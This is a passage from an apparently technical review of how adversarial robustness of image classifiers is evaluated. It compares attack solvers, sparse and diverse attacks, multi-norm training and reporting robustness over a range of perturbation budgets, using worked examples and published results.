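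The 2022 version of the table made the second solver look more valuable because it had no "both" columns, so readers could only compare the pool with single searches. On ImageNet-100 with ℓ∞, the best single search left 48.0% accuracy and the pool left 45.2%, and Liang and colleagues described the two solvers as complementary. The fuller 2023 table suggests that most of that 2.8-point gap came from combining losses.

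The figures support the conclusion that an evaluator who uses one loss will overestimate robustness, and that it is hard to know in advance which loss to choose. For APGD, cross-entropy did better on ImageNet-100 and the margin loss did better on CIFAR-10. The figures give little support to the further claim that an evaluator must include as many solvers as possible to cover as many patterns as possible. Adding PWCF, the solver with the wider range of patterns, to APGD with both losses lowered robust accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.40 points.

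Even the benefit of a second loss may be smaller than it looks, because a second search has new random starts and could succeed for that reason alone. The table doesn't include a control that runs the same search twice. A smaller concern is that PWCF's tolerance would let one colour value exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 by 0.01, or a third. If Liang and colleagues also applied this tolerance when they scored the perturbations, a few of the extra successes could be slightly over budget, which would matter because the gains are only about seven pictures.

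Nor do the tests show that PWCF would add anything to the full AutoAttack package. All four searches were untargeted, meaning that they accepted any wrong category. Two of AutoAttack's standard attacks, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* lists them, aim at particular wrong categories, and these were not in the pool. (Liang and colleagues did run Square Attack, AutoAttack's gradient-free method. It was weaker than APGD in every row.)

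Changing the settings of a single solver made far more difference than using a second solver. Between 2022 and 2023, Liang and colleagues changed how PWCF handled the constraints and lowered the cap on cross-entropy from 10 to about 2.3 for CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 tests with ℓ∞, PWCF's attack became stronger with margin loss, as the model's accuracy under attack fell from 72.8% to 68.2%. The attack became weaker with cross-entropy, as accuracy rose from 73.6% to 88.7%, not far below the model's 90.8% on unaltered images. They attribute the weak cross-entropy results to poor scaling, because the gradient grows with the loss and upsets the balance with the constraints.

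A single attack, if improved enough, can also outperform a collection of attacks. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that recent studies have outperformed AutoAttack without combining several methods. If so, using varied attacks partly makes up for the lack of an effective search.

### Searches where a failure was known to exist

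When a search finds no adversarial example, it is usually unclear whether none exists or the search missed one, but in two of their experiments Liang and colleagues had good reason to believe the search had missed one.

The first experiment used 60 CIFAR-10 images and two unusual distances, ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, for which PGD has no ready-made projection. PWCF first searched for the smallest change that made the model fail on each image. It then ran two loss-maximising searches, with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times the size of that change. The larger budget had to contain a failure because PWCF had already found one at a smaller size, unless it had accepted a point just short of the boundary. A perfect search at the larger budget would therefore have left 0% of the images without a failure.

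| Distance | Unbroken at 0.8 × radius | Unbroken at 1.2 × radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ8 | 93.33% | 1% |

With ℓ1.5, PWCF missed a failure on about eight of the 60 pictures, even though the same program had found one within a smaller distance. The fixed-budget runs had a cap of 400 iterations and the smallest-change runs 4,000, which may explain some of the misses. At 0.8 times the radius, PWCF found failures on one picture with ℓ1.5 and four with ℓ8, so the radius from the smallest-change runs was at least 25% too large on those pictures.

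Liang and colleagues take these results as a sign that PWCF solves both problems reasonably well, which seems fair. But for ℓ1.5, a robust accuracy of 13% would have been due entirely to the search failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

The second experiment used the perceptual distance. To compute it, one feeds both pictures to a pretrained network such as AlexNet, an early image classifier, collects the outputs of its intermediate layers, and takes the ℓ2 distance between the two collections. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi had used a budget of 0.5. On 85 ImageNet-100 pictures, PWCF found a radius far below 0.5 every time. The budget was therefore too large in the sense that matters here, and a competent search should have succeeded on every picture. Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with the three methods that Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed, using the whole validation set:

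| Method | Success, cross-entropy | Success, margin | Over budget, cross-entropy | Over budget, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 25.5% | 38.5% | 5.44% | 0% |
| Fast-LPA | 3.54% | 56.8% | 73.8% | 41.6% |
| LPA | 80.5% | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PWCF | 93.6% | 100% | 0.62% | 0% |

PWCF's 100% success rate proves that every picture had a perturbation within the budget that fools the model, so any lower rate in the table means that the search missed perturbations that exist. With the margin loss, PPGD still succeeded on only 38.5% of the pictures. Even this rate may overstate its performance, because the model misclassifies about 25% of the pictures without any attack. If the success rates cover all 5,000 pictures, as the stated definition suggests, PPGD fooled the model on only about 18% of the pictures that the model had classified correctly.

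Many perturbations within the budget fooled the model, but this didn't help PPGD or Fast-LPA, which failed in different ways. PPGD, which approximates the distance by a linear function and projects, stayed within the budget but often didn't reach a wrong prediction because it couldn't move through the allowed set properly. Fast-LPA penalizes distance but never projects, and with cross-entropy, nearly three quarters of its final images were over the limit and didn't count.

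The ℓ1 row of the accuracy table is a third case of the same kind, though Liang and colleagues don't present it that way. APGD with the margin loss found a misclassification within the budget of 12 for every image, but PWCF with cross-entropy found none for 17.93% of them.

These results qualify the two-number example, where misses occurred only when the budget was barely above the radius. The 1.2 test fits that pattern, but in the perceptual test misses occurred even though the budget was far above the radius for every image examined. A larger budget makes failures easier to find if the solver can handle the loss and the constraint, but it may hardly help otherwise.

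### Comparisons on equal terms

One weakness of the pooled table is that a PWCF run takes much more computation than an APGD run. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this kind of imbalance. They tested 102 versions of 20 gradient-based attacks and gave each version the same number of queries, counting both the passes that compute a network's scores and those that compute gradients. They also kept the best perturbation each attack found at any point, whereas many programs return only the last.

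AttackBench scores an attack over a range of budgets. For each picture it takes the smallest failing change that any of the attacks found, and treats this as the best available answer. It then plots robust accuracy against the budget, once for the attack and once for the pool of best answers, and measures the areas A and A* under the two curves. With ρ for the accuracy on unaltered pictures and ε₀ for the budget at which the pool brings accuracy to zero, the score (called optimality) is

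$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

If ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 1, A = 0.36 and A* = 0.30, the score is 0.54/0.60, or 90%. An attack that always matched the pool would score 100%.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a summary covering nine networks, reports that four attacks, including APGD, consistently did better than the rest. APGD is therefore a demanding baseline for PWCF, which may help explain why pooling added so little. The paper also reports that the same attack could perform very differently in different software libraries. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in ART. The paper attributes such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Someone who compared two solvers with the ART version of APGD could easily mistake a software problem for a difference in patterns.

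However, AttackBench ranks attacks one at a time. An attack with a mediocre score might still find the few failures that the top attack misses, and the ranking wouldn't show it. The best available answer is also only an estimate, so the top attack can score close to 100% even if all 102 versions miss a small change that makes the model fail.

The overlap between two solvers gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed, much like the capture-recapture method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. On ImageNet-100 with ℓ2, APGD and PWCF both broke the same 1,702 images, APGD alone broke 7 more, and PWCF alone broke 20 more. If the two solvers missed failures independently, the expected number missed by both would be 7 × 20 / 1,702, or less than one image.

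The two solvers aren't independent, because both follow the gradients of the same network with the same two losses. An image that is hard for one to attack is probably hard for the other. On a model like the CIFAR-10 defence whose cross-entropy gradients were almost all zero, two solvers that relied on cross-entropy could give similar robust accuracies that were both far too high.

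## Attacks designed to find sparse or varied failures

In an ordinary attack, the norm, loss and solver influence the form of the perturbations as a side effect. Some attacks control that form deliberately by adding a term to the objective or a constraint to the search. The aim is usually to find either a sparse perturbation, which changes few numbers, or a set of perturbations that differ from one another.

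Sparse failures are not necessarily varied. In the two-number example, where the prediction flips at 2u + v ≥ 2, the changes (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 0) each alter only one number, but they are all the same kind of failure. A second run of an attack that minimises the number of changed pixels may therefore not find anything new. The restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran on real pictures found failures that were varied but not sparse. The perturbations were almost at right angles to each other, and an ℓ∞ search tends to change nearly every number.

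### How an ℓ1 penalty sets numbers to zero

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, penalise both the ℓ1 and the ℓ2 size of a change, a combination that statisticians call an elastic net. Their attack solves

$$\min_{x' \in [0,1]^n} \ c\,L(x',t) + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2$$

Here t is the wrong category the attacker wants, and L measures how far t is from having the highest score. The weight c sets how much L counts relative to the size of the change, and the program tries several values of c. The weight β controls the ℓ1 penalty, and when β = 0 the problem reduces to Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack.

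Each iteration takes a gradient step on L and the ℓ2 term, then soft-thresholds the result. Soft-thresholding moves every coordinate of the change towards zero by β, stopping at zero if the coordinate would cross it. If the change after the gradient step is (0.30, 0.04, −0.12, −0.02) and β is 0.05, soft-thresholding gives (0.25, 0, −0.07, 0). An ℓ2 penalty would instead multiply all four numbers by the same factor. A factor of 0.8 gives (0.24, 0.032, −0.096, −0.016), where no coordinate is zero. The ℓ1 penalty pulls equally hard on large and small coordinates, while the pull of a squared ℓ2 penalty weakens as a coordinate shrinks. In this example, soft-thresholding lowers the sparsity ratio from 1.47 to 1.23, while multiplying by 0.8 leaves it unchanged.

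(A textbook version of this step would use β times the step size as the threshold. With the initial step size of 0.01, the published rule penalises ℓ1 size about 100 times as heavily as the objective suggests.)

On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average ℓ1 size of the perturbation from 22.63 to 13.56. The average ℓ2 size rose from 1.95 to 2.40, and the largest single change rose from 0.51 to 0.85, because the attack made bigger changes to fewer pixels. The attack reached its target category every time at both settings.

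The same penalty had almost no effect under a different solver, so adding a sparsity term to the objective helps only if the solver can optimise it effectively. When Chen and colleagues replaced soft-thresholding with a change of variables and a standard optimiser, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average ℓ1 size only from 22.46 to 22.27.

A strong penalty can also narrow the search to one kind of failure. If the elastic-net attack has to cross the line 2u + v = 2 in the two-number example, its best answer is

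$$u = 0.8 + \beta/10, \qquad v = 0.4 - \beta/5$$

until β reaches 2. At β = 0 this is the nearest ℓ2 failure, (0.8, 0.4). At β = 2 it is (1, 0), and it stays there for any larger β. Every restart then returns the same change to u, although failures that change both numbers, or only v, still exist.

Chen and colleagues describe their adversarial examples as a distinct set, but they measured only success rates and perturbation sizes. In a transfer test on MNIST, they made examples on an undefended network and tried them on a defended one. The elastic-net examples succeeded nearly 99% of the time at their best setting, and the ℓ2 examples about 88%. This suggests that the elastic-net attack differs usefully from the ℓ2 attack, but it doesn't show that the elastic-net examples differ from one another.

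An attacker can also choose a norm between ℓ1 and ℓ2. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied the exponent p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. For each norm they chose the budget that cut a model's accuracy to a third of its normal value, to make the attacks equally damaging. The attack for p = 1 uses a different algorithm from the others, so they added a run at p = 1.01 to separate the effect of the norm from that of the algorithm. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness (how gradually the change varies across the image). Their two sparsity measures, one of which is the ℓ1-to-ℓ2 ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each describe one perturbation at a time, so neither can detect a search that keeps returning the same one.

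### Limits on the number of pixels

An ℓ0 attack may change at most k pixels, each to any colour. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) sets the budget for training on CIFAR-10 at 120 pixels, or 360 colour values. Two perturbations within this budget can be almost 27 apart in ℓ2 distance, compared with about 3.5 for two ℓ∞ perturbations at 8/255. The paper links this greater distance to a less smooth loss during training.

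The gradient is also less reliable here, because it predicts the effect of a small change, and turning a pixel from black to white is a large one. Current attacks deal with this in different ways. Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD) splits the perturbation into a mask, which selects the pixels, and a set of magnitudes (*SegPAR*, 2026), then takes gradient steps on both. Sparse random search (Sparse-RS) ignores the gradient, swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if the loss improves. The standard test, sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), runs two versions of sPGD plus Sparse-RS.

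*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines the two approaches in one attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS). GRS uses the gradient, with some randomness, to choose which pixels to add and drop, and also uses it to pick an extreme colour for each new pixel. It then computes the real loss and keeps the swap only if the loss has improved. Until a swap succeeds, it generally doesn't propose the same pixel twice. This rule is a small variety constraint, and how much it helps depends on the model. Without it, one CIFAR-10 model kept 4.0 points more accuracy under attack, but the difference was at most 0.4 points on the other four models.

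A worked example in the paper shows why checking the loss matters. Suppose that 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels help the attacker, and that a set of 20 pixels fools the model if it contains at least ten of them. About 2 × 10³³ sets qualify, but a search that uses neither the loss nor the gradient finds one at most once in 70 million steps. Swapping pixels at random and keeping only the swaps that improve the loss takes about 300 steps.

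The table gives the robust accuracy (%) that each attack left on three of the models, so lower means stronger.

| Model and pixel limit | sPGD, better version | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS | sAA and GRS pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (20) | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks (20) | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks (50) | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 23.4 |

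GRS was significantly stronger than sAA in eight of the 18 main settings, and in 17 it was either better or within one point. It uses 3 units of computation per picture, compared with up to 7 for sAA.

GRS still doesn't make the other attacks redundant. On the ImageNet transformer, pooling it with sAA lowered accuracy by another 3.0 points. Liang and colleagues gained only 0.07 to 0.14 points by pooling solvers under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, so varied searches seem to matter more when the attack also has to choose which pixels to change. Some of the 3.0-point gain may come from extra computation, since the pool uses up to ten units and more runs of GRS might have broken some of the same pictures. The figures also count broken pictures without comparing the perturbations, so they don't measure how many kinds of failure the pool found.

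Group-sparse attacks keep or remove whole blocks of numbers, such as the three colour values of a pixel or all the values in a patch. The usual penalty is the sum of the blocks' ℓ2 lengths. The corresponding soft-thresholding step shortens each block by β and sets blocks of length β or less to zero. With β = 0.05, the block (0.03, 0.04, 0) has length 0.05 and disappears, while (0.12, 0.16, 0) has length 0.20 and becomes (0.09, 0.12, 0). Duhme and colleagues cite a recent attack of this type, ATOS, whose grouped perturbations highlight the features relevant to a category. Grouping makes a perturbation easier to interpret, but like any sparsity penalty it favours the block that achieves the attack with the smallest penalty each time.

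### Spreading out the starts and the targets

The simplest way to look for varied failures is to restart the search from random points. These starts can have very different pixel values and still produce almost the same network output. If a score depends equally on all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, moving every number by the full budget in the direction that raises the score changes it 96 times as much as a typical random start does, because random changes mostly cancel out.

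Output-diversified initialisation, which Tashiro, Song and Ermon proposed in 2020, chooses starting points that give varied network outputs. Before each run, it draws a random weight for every category, takes a few gradient steps to raise the weighted sum of the category scores, and starts the attack from there. One run might start where the scores for "cat" and "lorry" are unusually high, and another where "bird" is high and "cat" is low. The runs may still converge on the same failure, so a study of how varied the failures are has to compare the end points too.

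Whether restarts beat a single longer run depends on how long each run is. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this with their probability margin attack (PMA), which maximises the probability of the strongest wrong category minus that of the right one. With the total fixed at 100 steps, robust accuracy on one CIFAR-10 model was 67.72% after a single run, 67.80% after two shorter runs and 68.18% after five 20-step runs, so restarts weakened the attack. The other five models showed the same pattern. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* used much longer runs and found that two runs of 10,000 steps beat one run of 23,000 on 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 settings. Presumably restarts help more here because a 10,000-step run has little left to gain from further steps, while a 20-step run is still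 improving when it stops.

PMA varies its attack by alternating between two openings on successive runs. For the first 25 steps, a run either raises the wrong category's probability or lowers the right one's. However, Xie and colleagues got their best results with a single run, which uses only one opening. Like cross-entropy, the probability margin also has a gradient that nearly vanishes when a network is almost certain of the right answer, which weakens the attack.

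A multi-target attack runs separately for each wrong category it targets. Two runs that reach their targets must have found different mistakes, whereas random restarts may find the same one again. In tests by Xie and colleagues, targeted Auto-PGD used nine target categories with 100 steps for each. Nine targets cover every wrong category on CIFAR-10, but fewer than 1% of those on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

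Xie and colleagues also paired PMA with each of 16 other attacks on ten CIFAR-10 models. Targeted Auto-PGD worked best. Adding its strongest version lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.05 to 0.23 points on nine models and 0.52 on the tenth, while adding ordinary PGD with cross-entropy lowered it by at most 0.03. They suggest that PMA and targeted Auto-PGD may explore the most distinct directions, but they measured accuracy, not the directions themselves. Part of the advantage may come from extra searching, since the targeted attack had 900 steps and ordinary PGD had 100.

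Attackers can vary more than restarts. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts: four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms, four optimisers, and two optional features (random restarts and a change of variables). Combining these gives 576 attacks, 568 of them new. The researchers compared each attack with the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget. Across seven datasets, the ranking depended heavily on the data, the norm and whether the model had adversarial training, and the benefit of one part depended on the others. The conflicting results on restarts are therefore less surprising, and an evaluator can't pick one best attack in advance. However, the 576 attacks may still find similar perturbations despite their different designs.

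### Learning a distribution over perturbations

Instead of running a search many times, an attacker can look for a probability distribution q over the allowed perturbations, and reward it for being spread out:

$$\max_q \ \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim q}\big[\ell(y, f(x+\delta))\big] + \tau H(q)$$

The first term is the average loss of a perturbation drawn from q. H(q) is the entropy, which is highest when q spreads its probability evenly over the whole perturbation set. Without restrictions on the form of q, the solution is

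$$q(\delta) \propto e^{\,\ell(y, f(x+\delta))/\tau}$$

When the entropy weight τ is small, nearly all the probability is concentrated around the perturbation with the highest loss, and increasing τ spreads it out until sampling from the distribution is close to random guessing.

The two-number example shows what the weight trades away. With an ℓ1 budget of 2 and the margin loss 2u + v − 2, the exact solution gives these figures:

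| Entropy weight τ | Draws that fool the classifier | Share of successful draws that change v more than u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 9% |
| 1 | 69% | 16% |
| very large | 17% | 25% |

At τ = 0.1, almost every draw fools the classifier, but nearly all of them resemble (2, 0). Raising τ to 1 produces more failures that rely on v, but almost a third of the draws no longer fool the classifier.

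Much of this trade-off comes from the loss. The 0/1 loss counts every failure equally, so with τ = 0.1, 99.98% of the draws succeed and 25% of those change v more than u. But the 0/1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so a gradient method can't optimize it directly. A capped margin loss like the one Liang and colleagues used is a reasonable compromise.

A real attack on thousands of numbers would also need a manageable form for q, such as a bell-shaped distribution around one centre. If the failures lie in two separate clusters, such a distribution will either miss one or waste draws on the space between them. A distribution can also have high entropy because it adds harmless noise to thousands of background pixels, even if every draw relies on the same change to the object. An entropy bonus therefore needs a separate check of variety, such as the number of wrong categories the draws reach or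 how much the pixels that matter overlap between draws.

### Training against several norms

If attacks find different patterns, a network that resists one pattern may be vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that this is unavoidable for some problems. In their model, each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the category, and many weak, noisy features that lean slightly towards the category.

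If there are 10,000 weak numbers with an average lean of 0.03, their sum gives the correct category about 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the lean of every weak number but barely affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong number, but would need a budget of 600 to reverse all the weak ones. A classifier can rely on the strong number or the weak ones, but either choice leaves it vulnerable to one of the attackers. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier's error on this task, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is the error rate of always giving the same answer.

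Real images may not behave this way, so they also trained networks on several attacks at once. One method trained on the most damaging example found by any attack, and another trained on all the examples. Networks trained to resist several types of perturbation usually had error rates 5 to 10 points higher than those trained for a single type. On MNIST, a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks kept only about half its accuracy under gradient-free attacks. Training had masked the network's gradients, which made it look robust to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training.

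Chen and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same effect. After they retrained an MNIST network on elastic-net examples, the average ℓ1 size of a successful elastic-net attack rose from 14.11 to 17.04. Retraining on ℓ2 examples raised it only to 15.49.

In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, nine CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks kept only 3% to 12% accuracy when GRS changed 20 pixels. Those changes can add up to an ℓ2 size of 7.7, about 15 times the customary ℓ2 budget, so the models may have failed because of the size of the changes rather than their pattern. Comparing two sparse attacks with the same 20-pixel limit avoids this problem. A network trained against sPGD kept 75% accuracy against sPGD but only 35% against Sparse-RS, so it had learned to resist sPGD's search much better than sparse changes in general.

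Training methods have also moved beyond a fixed list of norms. Duhme and colleagues trained models on adversarial examples, drawing a new norm exponent between 1 and 2 for each one. This covers a continuous range of patterns but leaves out ℓ∞ and ℓ0. Even a complete list of norms can miss combinations of perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for one class of linear models, mixing ℓ∞ noise with a small rotation gives a stronger attack than choosing between them.

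### What an ensemble costs

Varied attacks take a lot of computation, and most of the extra computation finds no additional failures. In a timing test by Xie and colleagues on one ImageNet model, PMA took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328 seconds. The model's accuracy was 16.64% under PMA and 16.54% under AutoAttack. Across five models, accuracy was 0.10 to 0.76 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PMA.

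Combining PMA with targeted Auto-PGD took about a quarter of AutoAttack's time and lowered accuracy slightly further than AutoAttack did on all 29 models tested, by 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points. Xie and colleagues then added more attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 models, for a total of 17. On nine of those models, the last twelve attacks together lowered accuracy by no more than 0.05 points.

The tenth model, which combines the outputs of two classifiers, was an exception. The last twelve attacks lowered its accuracy by 0.51 points. Its accuracy was 68.43% under PMA alone and 67.07% under all 17 attacks, a gap of 1.36 points, although Xie and colleagues say that one attack comes within 1% of the full set on these models. An evaluator could drop most of the ensemble and lose very little when testing only conventional models, but would need the extra attacks for an unconventional defence like this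 one.

PMA needs little compute, so Xie and colleagues could run a much larger test. They selected a million captioned web pictures and attacked five leading ImageNet models on them. They estimated that AutoAttack would need several months for this, so they ran it on a random 10,000 of the pictures. The share of pictures on which PMA failed to change the model's prediction fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19% on the web pictures. They take this as a sign that small test sets hide weaknesses. That may be so, but the drop probably has more to do with the kind of picture than with the size of the test. The web pictures had no ImageNet labels, and many may show nothing from the 1,000 categories. If a model's prediction for such a picture is only a guess, an attack can easily change it.

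## Tests across a range of budgets

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from one budget per distance. Testing many budgets gives a curve of robust accuracy, which starts at the model's ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as ε grows. Robustness radii contain the same information. Suppose five pictures have radii of 0 (the model already misclassifies this one), 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 2. Robust accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0.2, 60% at 0.5, 20% at 1 and zero from 2 onwards.

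*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an early guide to testing defences, recommends plotting accuracy against perturbation budget. It points out that an attack that searches for the smallest successful change to each picture gives the whole curve in one run. The evaluator sorts the sizes of these changes and counts how many fall within each budget. An attack that maximises loss has to be rerun at every budget, or use binary search to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each picture.

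The guide also recommends extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches 0%, because an attack with no limit on the change should always succeed. If the curve levels off above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. For ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 is a useful check because an attack can turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square a single label, so its true robust accuracy on a test set with ten equally common categories can't be above 10%.

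### Radii on real pictures

Liang and colleagues estimated radii with AutoAttack's FAB and with PWCF on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, using one perceptually trained model for each dataset. The last column of the table gives the budget they used for the same distance in their accuracy tests.

| Pictures and distance | FAB mean | FAB median | PWCF mean | PWCF median | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
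| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 13.92 | 10.50 | 12.02 | 7.29 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0245 | 0.0298 | 0.0252 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ1 | 435.4 | 400.6 | 408.1 | 390.6 | 1,200 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 6.75 | 6.81 | 6.71 | 6.88 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.016 |

All these figures are upper bounds. In the first row, a minority of pictures have very large radii, which pull PWCF's mean far above its median, to almost exactly the usual budget of 12. FAB's median of 10.50 is also slightly below 12.

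The 3.21 difference between the two medians overstates PWCF's advantage. When Liang and colleagues compared the solvers image by image, the median improvement was only 0.81. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the solvers hardly differed on average.

The first row can't be used to explain why APGD with the margin loss reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at an ℓ1 budget of 12, because the two results come from different models. The radii are for the perceptually trained model, while the 0% is for a model trained against ℓ1 attacks, whose radii Liang and colleagues don't report.

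For ImageNet-100 they did use the same model for both measurements, so the results can be roughly cross-checked. At an ℓ2 budget of 4.7, their pooled attacks left 40.46% of the validation pictures correctly classified, or 54% of those the model classifies correctly without an attack. The median radius of 6.88 means that half of the 85 pictures are still classified correctly at that larger budget. These figures agree only if very few pictures fail between 4.7 and 6.88, which seems unlikely given how widely the radii vary. Either the 85 pictures were easier to defend than average, or the searches overestimated many of the radii.

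### Budgets at which every model fails

The perceptually trained and ℓ2-trained models that both scored 0% earlier were tested at an ℓ1 budget of 1,200. PWCF's radii for the perceptually trained model had a mean of 408 and a standard deviation of 285, so hardly any picture could have survived at that budget, and the test could not rank the two models. At a budget near 391, about half the pictures would have survived PWCF's search on the perceptually trained model, so a more or less robust model could have scored differently.

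Even a standard budget can be too large to distinguish between models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models on 1,000 images each. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced three of the CIFAR-10 models to 0% accuracy, yet the best of the three had an average ℓ∞ radius about ten times that of the worst.

Whether a budget is too large for ranking models depends on the models. At the ℓ1 budget of 12, AutoAttack's results for the 20 CIFAR-10 models ranged from 0% to 52%, so the budget separated most of them quite well.

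An attack at a very large budget at least needs few queries, because AutoAttack stops working on a picture once it has found a failure. It needed an average of about 195 queries per picture on a model that scored 0%, and 7,566 on one that kept 77% accuracy. These figures imply that a picture that survives takes nearly 10,000 queries and one that fails takes a few hundred at most.

### Rankings that change with the budget

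Two models' curves can cross, so which model is more robust can depend on the budget. A familiar example is the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered pictures and robust accuracy. An ordinary model is usually more accurate than an adversarially trained one at ε = 0 but less accurate at the standard budget. Liang and colleagues suggest viewing these as two models that are each most robust at a different ε.

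The accuracy curves of models trained to be robust can also cross. Scionis and colleagues plot two such models on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks. At the standard budget of 0.5, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks keeps about 71% accuracy, and one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together keeps about 59%. The second model is more accurate at larger budgets, and its overall accuracy across the whole curve is slightly higher.

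They then ranked all the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks ranks 14th at the standard ℓ2 budget but third across the whole range of budgets. A change that large could alter which model a developer picks.

Their ℓ∞ evidence is weaker. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places, but at the standard budget three of them were within 0.9 points, or nine images out of 1,000. Models that close could swap places by chance. Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models trade places beyond the standard ℓ∞ budget, so most of the movement must have happened at smaller budgets.

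The choice of distance changed the rankings at least as much. The model with the best ℓ∞ curve on CIFAR-10 ranked 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. Testing every budget under only one distance would not have shown this.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared 16 defences by their curves of accuracy against perturbation budget, because accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not reflect a model's full behaviour. Leaderboards still use single budgets, presumably because models are easier to rank by one number.

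### The case for reporting the radius

Liang and colleagues would rather evaluators report each picture's radius than robust accuracy at one budget. The radius is specific to each picture, so evaluators can use it to find the pictures on which a model is most fragile. They also don't have to choose ε in advance, and ties between nearest failures don't change the radius.

Their own figures don't support their further claim that the radius is the more reliable measurement. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, FAB's radii imply that at least half the images survive a budget of 9, while PWCF's imply that at least half fail, even though both solvers were looking for the same quantity. The exact radius is at least as hard to find as the answer at any one budget, because it determines the answer at every budget.

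A search for radii needn't be weaker than a search at a fixed budget, though. Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD so that the budget changes during the attack. The attack first uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary. After each successful step, it shrinks the budget towards the size of the best failure found so far, and after each unsuccessful step it enlarges the budget.

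We can calculate the first estimate by hand in the two-number example, where the margin loss is 2u + v − 2. At the origin the margin is −2 and the gradient is (2, 1). Dividing 2 by the gradient's largest entry gives the ℓ1 radius, 1; dividing it by the gradient's length, √5, gives the ℓ2 radius, 0.894; and dividing it by the sum of the gradient's entries gives the ℓ∞ radius, 0.667. These values are exact for a flat boundary but only a starting point for a neural network.

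Scionis and colleagues combined this attack with other smallest-change searches, choosing the combination on 17 models and testing it on the other 13. With 12,000 queries per picture, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under ℓ2, even at the perturbation budget AutoAttack was run at, and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points. The comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because AutoAttack used at most about 7,000 queries per picture on these models, and often far fewer. Still, an evaluator who measures radii loses very little attack strength at the standard perturbation budget and also learns the model's accuracy at other budgets.

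### What one number for the whole curve leaves out

A leaderboard needs a single number, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests the mean or median distance. Scionis and colleagues use the area under the curve. Their Defense Optimality Index is a model's area divided by the area for an imaginary best defence, whose radius for each picture is the largest that any model in the pool achieves.

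The area is really just the mean radius. A picture with radius r counts as correct at every budget from 0 up to r, so it adds r to the total. With N pictures,

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

where ρ(ε) is robust accuracy at budget ε, and a picture that the model gets wrong without any attack has radius 0. The index therefore has the usual weakness of a mean, which is that a few very large values can dominate it. Take two models and three pictures:

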